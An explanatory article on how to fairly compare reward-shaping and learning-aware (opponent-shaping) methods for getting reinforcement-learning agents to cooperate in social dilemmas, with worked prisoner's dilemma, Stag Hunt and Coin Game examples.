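# How to compare reward-shaping and learning-aware methods for multi-agent cooperation fairly

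## What are the two families of method, and why are they hard to compare?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several agents learning by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. If every agent has its own rewards, each can improve its own position step by step and all of them can still end up worse off than they needed to be. This can happen in a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by defecting (taking the selfish option) but all do better if all cooperate. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the everyday examples of sharing a local fishery and keeping irrigation channels in repair.

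Researchers have built two broad families of method for getting self-interested learning agents to cooperate in such games. Reward shaping adds terms to an agent's rewards, such as a share of what the others earn. Learning-aware methods usually leave the rewards alone and let an agent account for the other agents' learning. Ranking both kinds in one table can mislead, even though papers test them in the same games and report similar scores. The reason has to do with what the agents are computing.

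### Games, returns and naive learners

The standard mathematical model is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as having a set of agents, a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. At every step, all agents act at once. The current state and their joint action determine each agent's expected reward and the probability of moving to each possible next state. In many test games, an agent sees only part of the state, such as the squares around it.

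An agent's policy assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent observes. The policy is often a neural network, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The agent's return is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Because the game and the policies both involve chance, a learner tries to maximize its expected return, V. With two agents, the first agent's expected return V₁ depends on both its own parameters θ₁ and the other agent's parameters θ₂.

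Much of the literature calls the other agents "opponents", even in games where nobody has to lose. "Co-player", the word Du and colleagues use, is more accurate. Under reward shaping, the training reward, which an agent learns from, differs from the original payoff, which the game itself gives the agent.

The usual baseline is the naive learner, which improves its own return and treats its co-players as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write its update as a small step uphill:

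θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

Here δ is the step size, and the slope measures how V₁ changes when θ₁ changes and θ₂ stays fixed. But the co-player updates θ₂ at the same time, so each naive learner follows a slope that the other's updates keep changing.

### Why naive learners usually defect

The simplest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same moment, to cooperate or defect. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent's own payoff comes first in each cell:

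| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the co-player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5.

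Repeating the game changes this, because a player can respond to one round in the next. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. Against it, steady cooperation earns 3 per round. Permanent defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of only 1.16 at γ = 0.96. Defecting every other round averages about 2.55, which is still less than 3. With these payoffs, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium whenever γ is at least 2/3. Foerster and colleagues cite the folk theorem from game theory, which implies that the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, of which this is one.

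Cooperative equilibria exist, but naive learners mostly miss them. Suppose both agents start out cooperating about half the time, regardless of what happened in the previous round. Then defecting earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3 per round on average, and cooperating earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Defecting doesn't reduce later rewards, because the co-player's next move does not depend on this one. The gradient therefore pushes both agents toward defection. Once both defect nearly always, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1, and no small change in its policy leads back to cooperation.

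*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes learners of this type as myopic because they make only local changes to their strategies. This myopia has little to do with how heavily they discount future rewards. Foerster and colleagues gave their naive learners a discount factor of 0.96 and exact gradients of the long-run return, and the agents still learned to defect. They averaged −1.98 per step over 50 training runs, in a version of the game where mutual defection gives each agent −2 and mutual cooperation gives each −1.

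The outcome is common but not inevitable. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports moderate cooperation among players that learn from history, even short-sighted ones. They sustain it through "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating their last move after a good result and switching after a bad one.

### The standard test games

In a matrix game, cooperating is a single move, but in the richer games below, an agent has to learn a course of behaviour that amounts to cooperating, and the other agents change as it learns.

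**Coin Game** puts two players, red and blue, on a small grid where red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. When both players grab every coin they can, about half the coins they take are the other player's colour. Each coin then gives 1 point to the player who takes it and takes an average of 1 point from the other, so both players' expected score is zero. The name covers several versions. Lee and colleagues use a 3 × 3 grid with two coins present and episodes of 16 steps. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a large suite of multi-agent test games, includes a version with episodes of at least 300 steps.

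**Cleanup** is a public goods problem, in which individuals give something up to provide a benefit everyone shares. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect from an orchard. Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Pollution builds up constantly, and players have to leave the orchard to remove it. Each player would rather pick apples while somebody else cleans, but if nobody cleans, no apples grow.

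**Harvest** is a commons problem, in which individuals are tempted to use up a shared resource. An apple is again worth 1 point, and it regrows faster when other apples are nearby. In the *Melting Pot 2.0* version, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none, so if players eat every apple in a patch, it stays empty for the rest of the episode. A lone player would have no reason to eat the last apple until the episode was nearly over, but in a group, someone else may eat the apple that one player spares.

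**The "in the Matrix" games** embed a matrix game in a larger world. Players walk around and collect tokens, each standing for one move, such as "cooperate" or "defect". One player then fires a beam at another, and the game rewards both based on the tokens they are carrying. A player with three cooperate tokens and one defect token counts as playing 75% cooperate and 25% defect. Against a pure cooperator, with the payoffs above, that player earns 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original versions as a group. In most of them, eight players share the map, so each must also decide whom to meet.

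The rules of a grid game don't show whether it is a social dilemma, so researchers test this by experiment. They train some agents to cooperate and others to defect, mix them in different proportions, and plot what each type earns against the number of cooperators. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this for nine environments in *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of many of these games. In Cleanup they found an incentive called greed, meaning that a defector earns more than a cooperator when enough others are cleaning. In Harvest and Coin Game they found fear instead, meaning that an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated, but better by defecting if some of the others defected. The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear, so these games resemble it less closely than the shared label "social dilemma" suggests.

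### One example of each family

Reward shaping adds a term to each agent's original payoff and trains the agent on the sum. In the simplest form, the added term is the partner's payoff. For two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3 = 6 to each, and exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 + 0 = 5. This removes the temptation to exploit, so the agents learn to cooperate without any change to their learning rule. The added term can also be a fraction of the others' payoffs, or something less direct. For example, Hughes and colleagues subtract one penalty when an agent earns more than the others (a rough model of guilt) and another when it earns less (envy).

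The effect can be large. In the Cleanup experiments of Guo and colleagues, agents trained on their own rewards ended with a return of 0 because none of them kept the river clean. Agents trained on the group's shared reward reached 970. The best result, 1,780, came from agents that weighted each co-player's reward half as much as their own. This may be because an agent can tell more easily which of its actions earned reward when its own apples count for more.

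Learning-aware methods keep the original payoffs and change the learning rule. A naive learner improves its policy against its partner's current policy. An agent using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, Foerster et al.) improves its policy against the one its partner will have after one more learning step, and it accounts for its own influence on that step. If it answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, its partner's gradient starts to point toward cooperation. A LOLA agent can discover this by looking one step ahead, and it benefits when its partner cooperates. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per step, compared with −1.98 for naive learners, and most LOLA runs ended in something like tit-for-tat.

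Most learning-aware methods aim to steer a co-player's learning in this way, which is called opponent shaping. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) distinguishes opponent shaping from ordinary reinforcement learning by its assumption that the other players are learners, whereas an ordinary learner assumes that its environment is stationary.

Reward shaping changes an agent's own training signal, while opponent shaping changes what other agents learn. A few methods do both, so the categories overlap. In Learning to Incentivise Others, which Du and colleagues review, an agent gives its co-players rewards and chooses them by working out how they will change the co-players' learning.

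### Equal scores from unequal experiments

Imagine a paper that trains a pair of agents of each kind in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and prints this table:

| Method (used by both agents) | Original payoff per round | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that also value their partner's payoff | 3.0 | 100% |
| Agents that anticipate their partner's next learning step | 3.0 | 100% |

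The two rows support different conclusions, even though their results look tied. In the first, somebody had the authority to rewrite both agents' rewards, so the result is evidence that ordinary learners cooperate once they care about each other's payoffs. In the second, both agents stayed selfish and each read the other's parameters during training, so the result is evidence that selfish agents can reach cooperation if they have that access. A company that controls a whole fleet of robots could use the first result and might not need the second. Neither may apply to agents with rival owners, who may refuse both to change their agents' goals and to publish their parameters.

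Four differences lie behind the identical scores: the objective, the information, the training budget and the question of who must adopt the method.

The **objective** is the quantity each agent maximises. At mutual cooperation, agents in the first row collect a training reward of 6 per round and those in the second row collect 3, so their training curves are not on the same scale. Scoring all agents by original payoff fixes the scale, but their aims still differ. A learning-aware agent cooperates when doing so increases its own payoff, and sometimes another strategy increases it more. When Foerster and colleagues paired one LOLA agent with one naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Lee and colleagues state that opponent shaping can be used to exploit others as well as to reach outcomes that are good for both.

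**Information** covers everything a method takes as input. An agent that values its partner's payoff needs access to that payoff, and Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe a smoothed record of every player's rewards. LOLA in its basic form also needs the partner's parameters and an assumption about how the partner learns. Parameters are privileged information, meaning an agent could not observe them just by playing. Access to them can account for much of a method's score. In Coin Game, pairs of LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its moves.

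A third gap is the **training budget**, which can differ enormously even within one family. Lee and colleagues compared a variant of their learning-aware method, DUOS, with an earlier one, M-FOS. They counted training in lifetimes, each a run of successive episodes during which a co-player keeps learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS trained on 256,000 lifetimes and M-FOS on about 2.8 million. In Coin Game, DUOS trained on 243,200 and M-FOS on roughly 900. A naive learner with a changed reward doesn't need to train over many lifetimes, but somebody has to find a good value for the added term, and that search takes training runs that may be left out of a results table. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained agents at five levels of reward sharing in each game, and the best level differed from game to game.

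Finally, the comparison depends on **who adopts the method**. In both rows of the imagined table, both agents use it. If only one agent uses reward shaping and counts its partner's payoff in full, it will cooperate whatever the partner does, since its shaped reward is 6 rather than 5 when the partner cooperates and 5 rather than 2 when the partner defects. A naive partner learns to defect against it, leaving the shaped agent with an original payoff of 0 and the partner with 5. A lone LOLA agent, as the figures above show, does better than its naive partner, though both do worse than a pair of LOLA agents would. Reward shaping doesn't always need every agent to adopt it, however. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues found that the envy penalty raised the group's return even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent used the game's punishment beam to fine the others for over-harvesting.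 The guilt penalty worked only when enough of the group had it.

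## When does a changed reward create a different game?

Strictly speaking, a changed reward always creates a different game, because the definition of a Markov game includes each agent's reward function. The difference matters for a comparison when the new reward also changes which behaviour is best. An added term can speed up learning and leave every equilibrium in place, or it can remove the dilemma that the method was meant to solve.

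McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrow two terms from social psychology. The "given matrix" holds the payoffs set by the rules of a game. The "effective matrix" holds the same outcomes as a player values them, including how much it cares about what others get, and players act on this matrix. For a learning agent, the original payoffs form the given matrix and the training rewards form the effective one.

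### Four ways to change a reward

Prosocial weighting mixes an agent's payoff with its partner's. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, train each agent on

uᵢ = (1 − w) · rᵢ + w · rⱼ

where rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, rⱼ is its partner's and w is the weight on the partner. An agent with w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = 0.5 counts both payoffs equally. Adding the partner's payoff in full, as in the earlier example, amounts to w = 0.5 with every number doubled, which changes no choices. In larger groups, rⱼ can stand for the average payoff or the total. With the total, a big group's payoffs swamp the agent's own.

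Inequity aversion penalises differences. The formula that Hughes and colleagues took from behavioural economics is, for N players,

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

with both sums running over the other players. The number α sets the strength of envy and β the strength of guilt. In a Markov game, two agents may pick equally many apples but at different moments, and a step-by-step comparison would penalise both for it. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

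Those values would not solve the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Exploiting a cooperator would still be worth 4.75, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and being exploited would be worth −25. Removing the temptation to exploit requires β above 0.4. Even then, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since envy can only make cooperating alone less attractive. The dilemma has become a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. Envy does help in Harvest, where envious agents fine the others.

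Social value orientation, the method of McKee and colleagues, gives each agent a target for how rewards should divide between itself and the rest. The agent computes an angle from the others' average reward and its own, and pays a penalty for missing its target θ*:

θ = arctan(average reward of others / own reward)

uᵢ = rᵢ − k · |θ* − θ|

The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if it gets the same as the others' average and 90° if the others get all the reward. Because the angle depends only on the ratio between the agent's reward and the others' average, an agent with a 45° target is not penalized for mutual defection, where the payoffs are low but equal. This may help explain why, in Cleanup, populations with a 45° target had an average collective return of 1.1, hardly better than the −9.9 of selfish populations. Populations with a 90° target reached 564, and populations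 with varied targets averaging 75° did best, at 1,939.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines an agent's reward as a·e + b·c, where e is the game's own reward, c measures the agent's causal influence on another agent's action, and a and b are weights. To compute c, the method compares the other agent's action probabilities, given what the first agent did, with what they would have been had the first agent acted differently. The formula doesn't include any co-player's payoff, so an agent earns the bonus for harmful influence as well as helpful influence. In a one-shot game with simultaneous moves, no agent can react to another, so c is zero and the dilemma is unchanged.

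### Shaping that preserves the equilibria

In reinforcement learning more broadly, reward shaping usually has the more modest aim of helping an agent learn faster. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, such as for scoring a goal in soccer, so a designer adds intermediate rewards. The risk is that the agent will pursue these instead of the final one.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), roughly a guess at how promising it is, and rewards the agent for moving from s to s′ by

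F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes, so all the potentials cancel except the first and last. The last term is zero because a final state's potential is defined as zero or, in an endless game with bounded potentials, because discounting shrinks it to zero. Shaping therefore shifts an agent's return by −Φ(s₀), which no policy can affect. The difference in return between any two policies against given co-players stays the same, so every best response and Nash equilibrium is preserved, even if each agent has a different potential.

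*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves that adding a potential-based shaping term to the rewards does not change the equilibria of a Markov game with any number of players. It also proves that if a shaping term F(s, s′) is not potential-based, there is some game in which adding it changes the equilibrium.

Their proof builds such a game from three states. Player 1 can go from the first state to the third directly or through the second, and the other players' actions have no effect. Potential-based shaping would add the same total to both routes. Suppose instead that F adds Δ more to the detour than to the direct route, and that the original game gives a reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for the detour. The direct route is better by Δ/2 in the original game, but shaping makes the detour better by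 Δ/2, so player 1's equilibrium policy changes.

The converse means that no other form of F is safe in every game, though other forms can be safe in particular games. A small prosocial weight, for example, leaves the equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma unchanged. The safety of potentials also limits what they can do. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma ends after a single decision, so a potential adds the same constant to all four cells of the matrix, and defection still dominates.

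Shaping that preserves the set of equilibria doesn't determine which one the agents will learn. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) points out that potential-based shaping does not guarantee convergence to more efficient equilibria. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with patient players, permanent defection and mutual tit-for-tat are both equilibria with or without the shaping, and learners could end up at either.

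Rewards that preserve a game's equilibria can also fail to produce stable learning. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains a network to supply frequent rewards that rank whole episodes in the same order as the original, infrequent ones. Abboud and Gal prove that, in deterministic environments, a reward with exactly the same ranking preserves the Nash equilibria. In their pathfinding experiments, agents that explored too little could still oscillate, and more exploration reduced the problem.

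A Stag Hunt shows that the choice among equilibria can matter a great deal. In the version that Peysakhovich and Lerer tested, two players who hunt together get 2 each, and a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. If a player who hunts alone loses 2, a selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. With w = 0.5, the threshold drops to 37.5%. Hunting together and foraging together are both still equilibria, but learners reach the better one from a wider range of starting points. In the experiments, making one agent of a pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

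### The prisoner's dilemma at different weights

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, prosocial weighting goes further and replaces the equilibrium. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the training rewards at weight w are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 5w |
| **Agent defects** | 5(1 − w) | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better once 3 exceeds 5(1 − w), which happens when w is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is better once 5w exceeds 1, which happens when w is above 0.2. The two thresholds divide the weights into three ranges:

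| Weight on partner | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Defect | Defect | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Defect | Cooperate | Chicken |
| Above 0.4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | No dilemma: cooperation dominates |

In Chicken, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one agent exploits the other. In a third equilibrium, both agents randomise, cooperating with probability 5w − 1. At w = 0.3, the exploiter's training reward is 3.5 and the cooperator's is 1.5. Both are higher than the 1 each would get from mutual defection, so both training curves would improve even though the cooperator's original payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

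The Chicken range comes from these payoffs, in which defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in their work on resolving social dilemmas through reward transfers. With those payoffs, defecting always gains 1 point, so both thresholds fall at w = 0.25 and the game switches directly from a dilemma to one in which cooperation dominates. A weight's success in one game is therefore little evidence that it will work in another.

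At w = 0.5, the two agents' training rewards are identical in every cell, so the agents become a team. Du and colleagues treat team games as a separate branch of the field, where the central difficulty is telling which agent's action earned the shared reward. Removing a conflict of interest can therefore make learning harder. Above 0.5, an agent's training reward gives more weight to its partner's payoff than to its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid such weights because the agent may then give up more than its partner gains.

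**In the repeated game**, the same thresholds have a different meaning, because agents can also reward and punish each other through their moves. Without shaping, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if γ is at least 2/3. With shaping, the requirement becomes

γ ≥ (2 − 5w) / (3 − 5w)

for weights below 0.4. It falls to 0.6 at w = 0.1 and to 0.5 at w = 0.2. A small weight therefore makes reciprocity easier to sustain, though permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Above 0.2 it no longer is, because an agent gains by cooperating even with a partner who never does. Above 0.4, agents can cooperate unconditionally and be in equilibrium, with no need for reciprocity at all.

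Two agents that cooperate at w = 0.1 may have learned to reciprocate, while two that cooperate at w = 0.5 may have learned only that cooperating earns more reward, yet both pairs could have identical scores. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, reciprocity breaks down from the last round backward, and Willis and colleagues note that making cooperation dominant then takes as much reward sharing as in a single round.

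### Is shaping a solution or a change of subject?

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) object that reward shaping "blurs the line between the problem setting" and the method. The paper introduces Shaper, a learning-aware method, and notes that earlier methods that avoided unconditional defection in complex games relied heavily on reward shaping.

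In the prisoner's dilemma with w = 0.5, for example, cooperation is the better move whatever the partner does, so an ordinary learner can find it without any ability to handle a conflict of interest. The experiment then shows only that the learner can maximise a reward. The objection is weaker at w = 0.1, where the agents still face a dilemma, and it doesn't apply to potential-based shaping, which keeps all the original equilibria.

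Willis and colleagues point out that self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt such rewards, and that proposals for shaping often don't explain where the additional reward comes from. For example, two owners might each choose w = 0 or w = 0.5 for their agent before a one-shot game. If both choose 0, the agents defect and each owner gets 1. If both choose 0.5, each gets 3. If only one does, that owner gets 0 and the other gets 5. The owners therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma that their agents originally faced, with the same four payoffs.

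This argument depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, an owner can gain by making its agent prosocial even if the other agent stays selfish, because the prosocial agent draws its partner toward the better equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that the partner has to be adaptive enough to learn to hunt, and that in a social dilemma it may exploit the prosocial agent instead.

The best reply to both objections is that some designers, like the company with the robot fleet mentioned earlier, control every agent, so their agents don't need a selfish reason to accept the rewards. The company wants to know whether agents trained on the new rewards do well by the original measure, such as parcels delivered, and it can test this in an experiment with shaped rewards.

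Other designers control the incentives but not the agents' goals. Mguni and colleagues consider a traffic authority that can charge tolls but can't make drivers care about one another. Their method simulates self-interested agents with reinforcement learning, observes the equilibrium they reach, and searches for the incentives that produce the best result for the whole system, including the cost of the incentives. One of their experiments had 2,000 agents. Because drivers pay the toll, it changes their actual payoffs as well as the signal they learn from.

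### Voluntary transfers

Self-interested agents can also change the game themselves by agreeing to share what they earn. In the scheme that Willis and colleagues call reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. An agent ends up with

rᵢ′ = s · rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents. For two agents, this is the prosocial formula with w = 1 − s. The difference is that the payoffs really change hands. An exploited agent with w = 0.4 has an original payoff of 0 and a training reward of 2. Under reward exchange with s = 0.6, it actually receives those 2 points, and the exploiter keeps 3.

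In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation becomes dominant when s, the share of its own payoff each agent keeps, is below 0.6. Both agents then cooperate, the transfers cancel out, and each finishes with 3 instead of 1. A selfish owner has a reason to sign such a contract if it takes effect only when both sign, because if either refuses, both defect. If only one agent gave away 40% of its payoff and still cooperated, its partner would do better by defecting, which would bring it 5, than by cooperating, which would bring it 4.2.

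The largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains dominant is the game's **self-interest level**. At exactly this level, an agent may be indifferent between its two moves. The lower the level, the further apart individual and group interests are, and the more agents must share. Equal sharing can be wasteful, however, because some agents may have no effect on one another. Willis and colleagues therefore let each agent choose which others to share with, and look for the arrangement that makes cooperation dominant while maximizing the smallest share any agent keeps. They call the resulting table of transfers a minimal reward transfer matrix.

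One of the paper's examples puts the players in a ring. Defecting earns a player 1 point, and cooperating gives 3 points to one particular neighbour. With three players, sharing rewards equally works only if each player keeps no more than 60% of its own. If each player instead gives the rest only to the player whose cooperation benefits it, each can keep 75%. With ten players, the limit drops to 25% under equal sharing but stays at 75% under targeted sharing. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the best matrix. Computation time roughly triples with each extra player, from 0.02 seconds for eight players to 86 seconds for seventeen.

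Transfers need a currency that all the agents value equally and some way to enforce the contract. They may also be unfair, since the method maximises the total reward without specifying how to divide it. And agents don't always have a reason to sign. In a game of Chicken that Willis and colleagues discuss, a player who expects the other to cooperate can get 4 by defecting but only 3 under the contract.

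Researchers have to estimate the self-interest level in a grid game because there are too many strategies to list and solve for it exactly. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) first trained agents without reward sharing. They then lowered s in stages and looked for the highest value at which the group did about as well as it ever would. This was a demanding test because the agents had to unlearn their selfish policies. With seven players, the estimate was 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest, and 0.25 to 0.29 for Cleanup. At s = 0.25, an agent values its own apple twice as much as any one co-player's, the same ratio that gave Guo and colleagues their best result in Cleanup.

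These estimates depend on the learners as well as the games. In the 2025 study, groups that started from policies trained without other agents also learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing than estimated, though more slowly. The estimates are based on five training runs per setting.

The same study tested a third game, Externality Mushrooms, in which players choose between mushrooms that benefit themselves and mushrooms that benefit others. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's return there. Selfish agents did badly when they trained with the full group from the start, but much better, while still selfish, when the researchers added players one at a time. Eating a shared mushroom makes more of that kind grow, which later benefits even a selfish agent. The agents that trained with the full group from the start had failed to discover this. Their poor results looked like a social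 dilemma but came from a learning problem, so changing the incentives was the wrong way to fix them.

The contracts in these experiments use one fixed share, agreed before play. Other methods, such as Learning to Incentivise Others (LIO), adjust rewards during the game. Another method, Reciprocator, rewards an agent for responding to co-players in kind, which also influences what those co-players learn.

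Reward transfers also make scores ambiguous. In a recording of Cleanup after training with reward exchange, one agent cleaned the river full time and picked no apples. Its original payoff was zero, but it received a share of the reward for every apple the others picked. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they report payoffs before or after transfers.

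## What does a learning-aware method optimise?

Most learning-aware agents maximise their own original payoff, as naive learners do. They differ in how much future learning they take into account. LOLA accounts for the co-player's next learning step, while M-FOS and its successors add up the returns over a whole lifetime of such steps. These choices can lead to very different behaviour in the same game with the same payoffs.

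### Looking one learning step ahead

A LOLA agent replaces V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step it expects the co-player to take. Foerster and colleagues assume that the co-player is a naive learner, so Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, with η as its step size. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The agent then needs the slope of this expression with respect to its own parameters. Both factors in the last product depend on θ₁, so the slope has three parts:

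∂V₁/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The first part is the naive learner's slope. The middle part corrects that slope for the co-player's expected next policy. The last part is the shaping term. In it, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how the agent's return changes with the co-player's policy, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how the co-player's slope changes with the agent's policy. The original LOLA drops the middle part, but some later versions keep it.

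A small example shows what the shaping term does. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting and −3 for being exploited. Cooperating then costs a player 1 point and gives its partner 2. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability x after the co-player has cooperated and y after it has defected, while the co-player cooperates with probability q in every round. The agent cooperates in a share qx + (1 − q)y of the rounds, so the average payoffs are

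V₁ = −2 + 2q − [qx + (1 − q)y]

V₂ = −2 + 2[qx + (1 − q)y] − q

The co-player's slope is 2(x − y) − 1, so it learns to cooperate only if x exceeds y by more than 0.5. A naive agent never reaches that gap, because its slopes are −q for x and −(1 − q) for y, so it lowers both and ends up always defecting. LOLA's shaping term adds 2η(2 − x + y) to the slope for x and subtracts the same amount from the slope for y. If x, y and q all start at 0.5, LOLA's slopes are −0.5 + 4η for x and −0.5 − 4η for y. With η above 1/8, the agent starts to move towards tit-for-tat, becoming more willing to cooperate after cooperation and less willing after defection.

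All of this requires that the agent can respond to the co-player's last move. In a single round it can't, and with these payoffs the shaping term is zero, so LOLA becomes a naive learner. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the term favours defection. A co-player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and only 1 by defecting against a defector, so an agent that cooperates more gives its co-player a stronger reason to defect. A large enough prosocial weight solves the same one-shot game. A comparison that uses one-shot games will therefore favour reward shaping, however good the learning-aware method is.

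### When both agents expect the other to give way

LOLA assumes a naive co-player, and that assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show what can go wrong with a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. The riders push on their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backward. To move together they need x + y to be close to zero, but each finds it easier to pedal forward. Their losses, which they try to minimise, are

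L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Both riders' slopes are 2(x + y) − 2, so naive learners stop changing when x + y = 1. Every such point is a Nash equilibrium where the two losses add up to zero.

LOLA agents don't stay at these points. Each rider would benefit if the other pushed less, and by pushing harder it gives the other a reason to do so. The shaping term is the product of the two effects, 2(x + y) × 2, which equals 4 wherever x + y = 1. Both riders therefore push harder, each expecting the other to yield. With a step size α below 1/4, they come to rest at

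x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)

which is always more than 1. At α = 0.1 the forces add up to 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9 per rider, exactly the average that Letcher and colleagues found in 300 training runs. Both riders are worse off on average than naive learners would be.

LookAhead drops the shaping term but keeps the middle part. A LookAhead agent anticipates the co-player's next step without trying to change it. LookAhead preserves the equilibria of the tandem game, but it mostly defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) puts the shaping term back with a weight p between 0 and 1. If the term points against LookAhead's update, SOS lowers p until the combined step no longer points against that update. It also shrinks p toward zero wherever the slopes are nearly flat, so shaping fades near a fixed point. SOS averaged a loss of zero in the tandem game and learned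 tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma.

Like the guarantee for potential-based reward shaping, this one preserves the game's equilibria but does not determine which one the agents reach. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues deliberately used a low threshold for fading out the shaping, so that the agents would not settle into a poor equilibrium.

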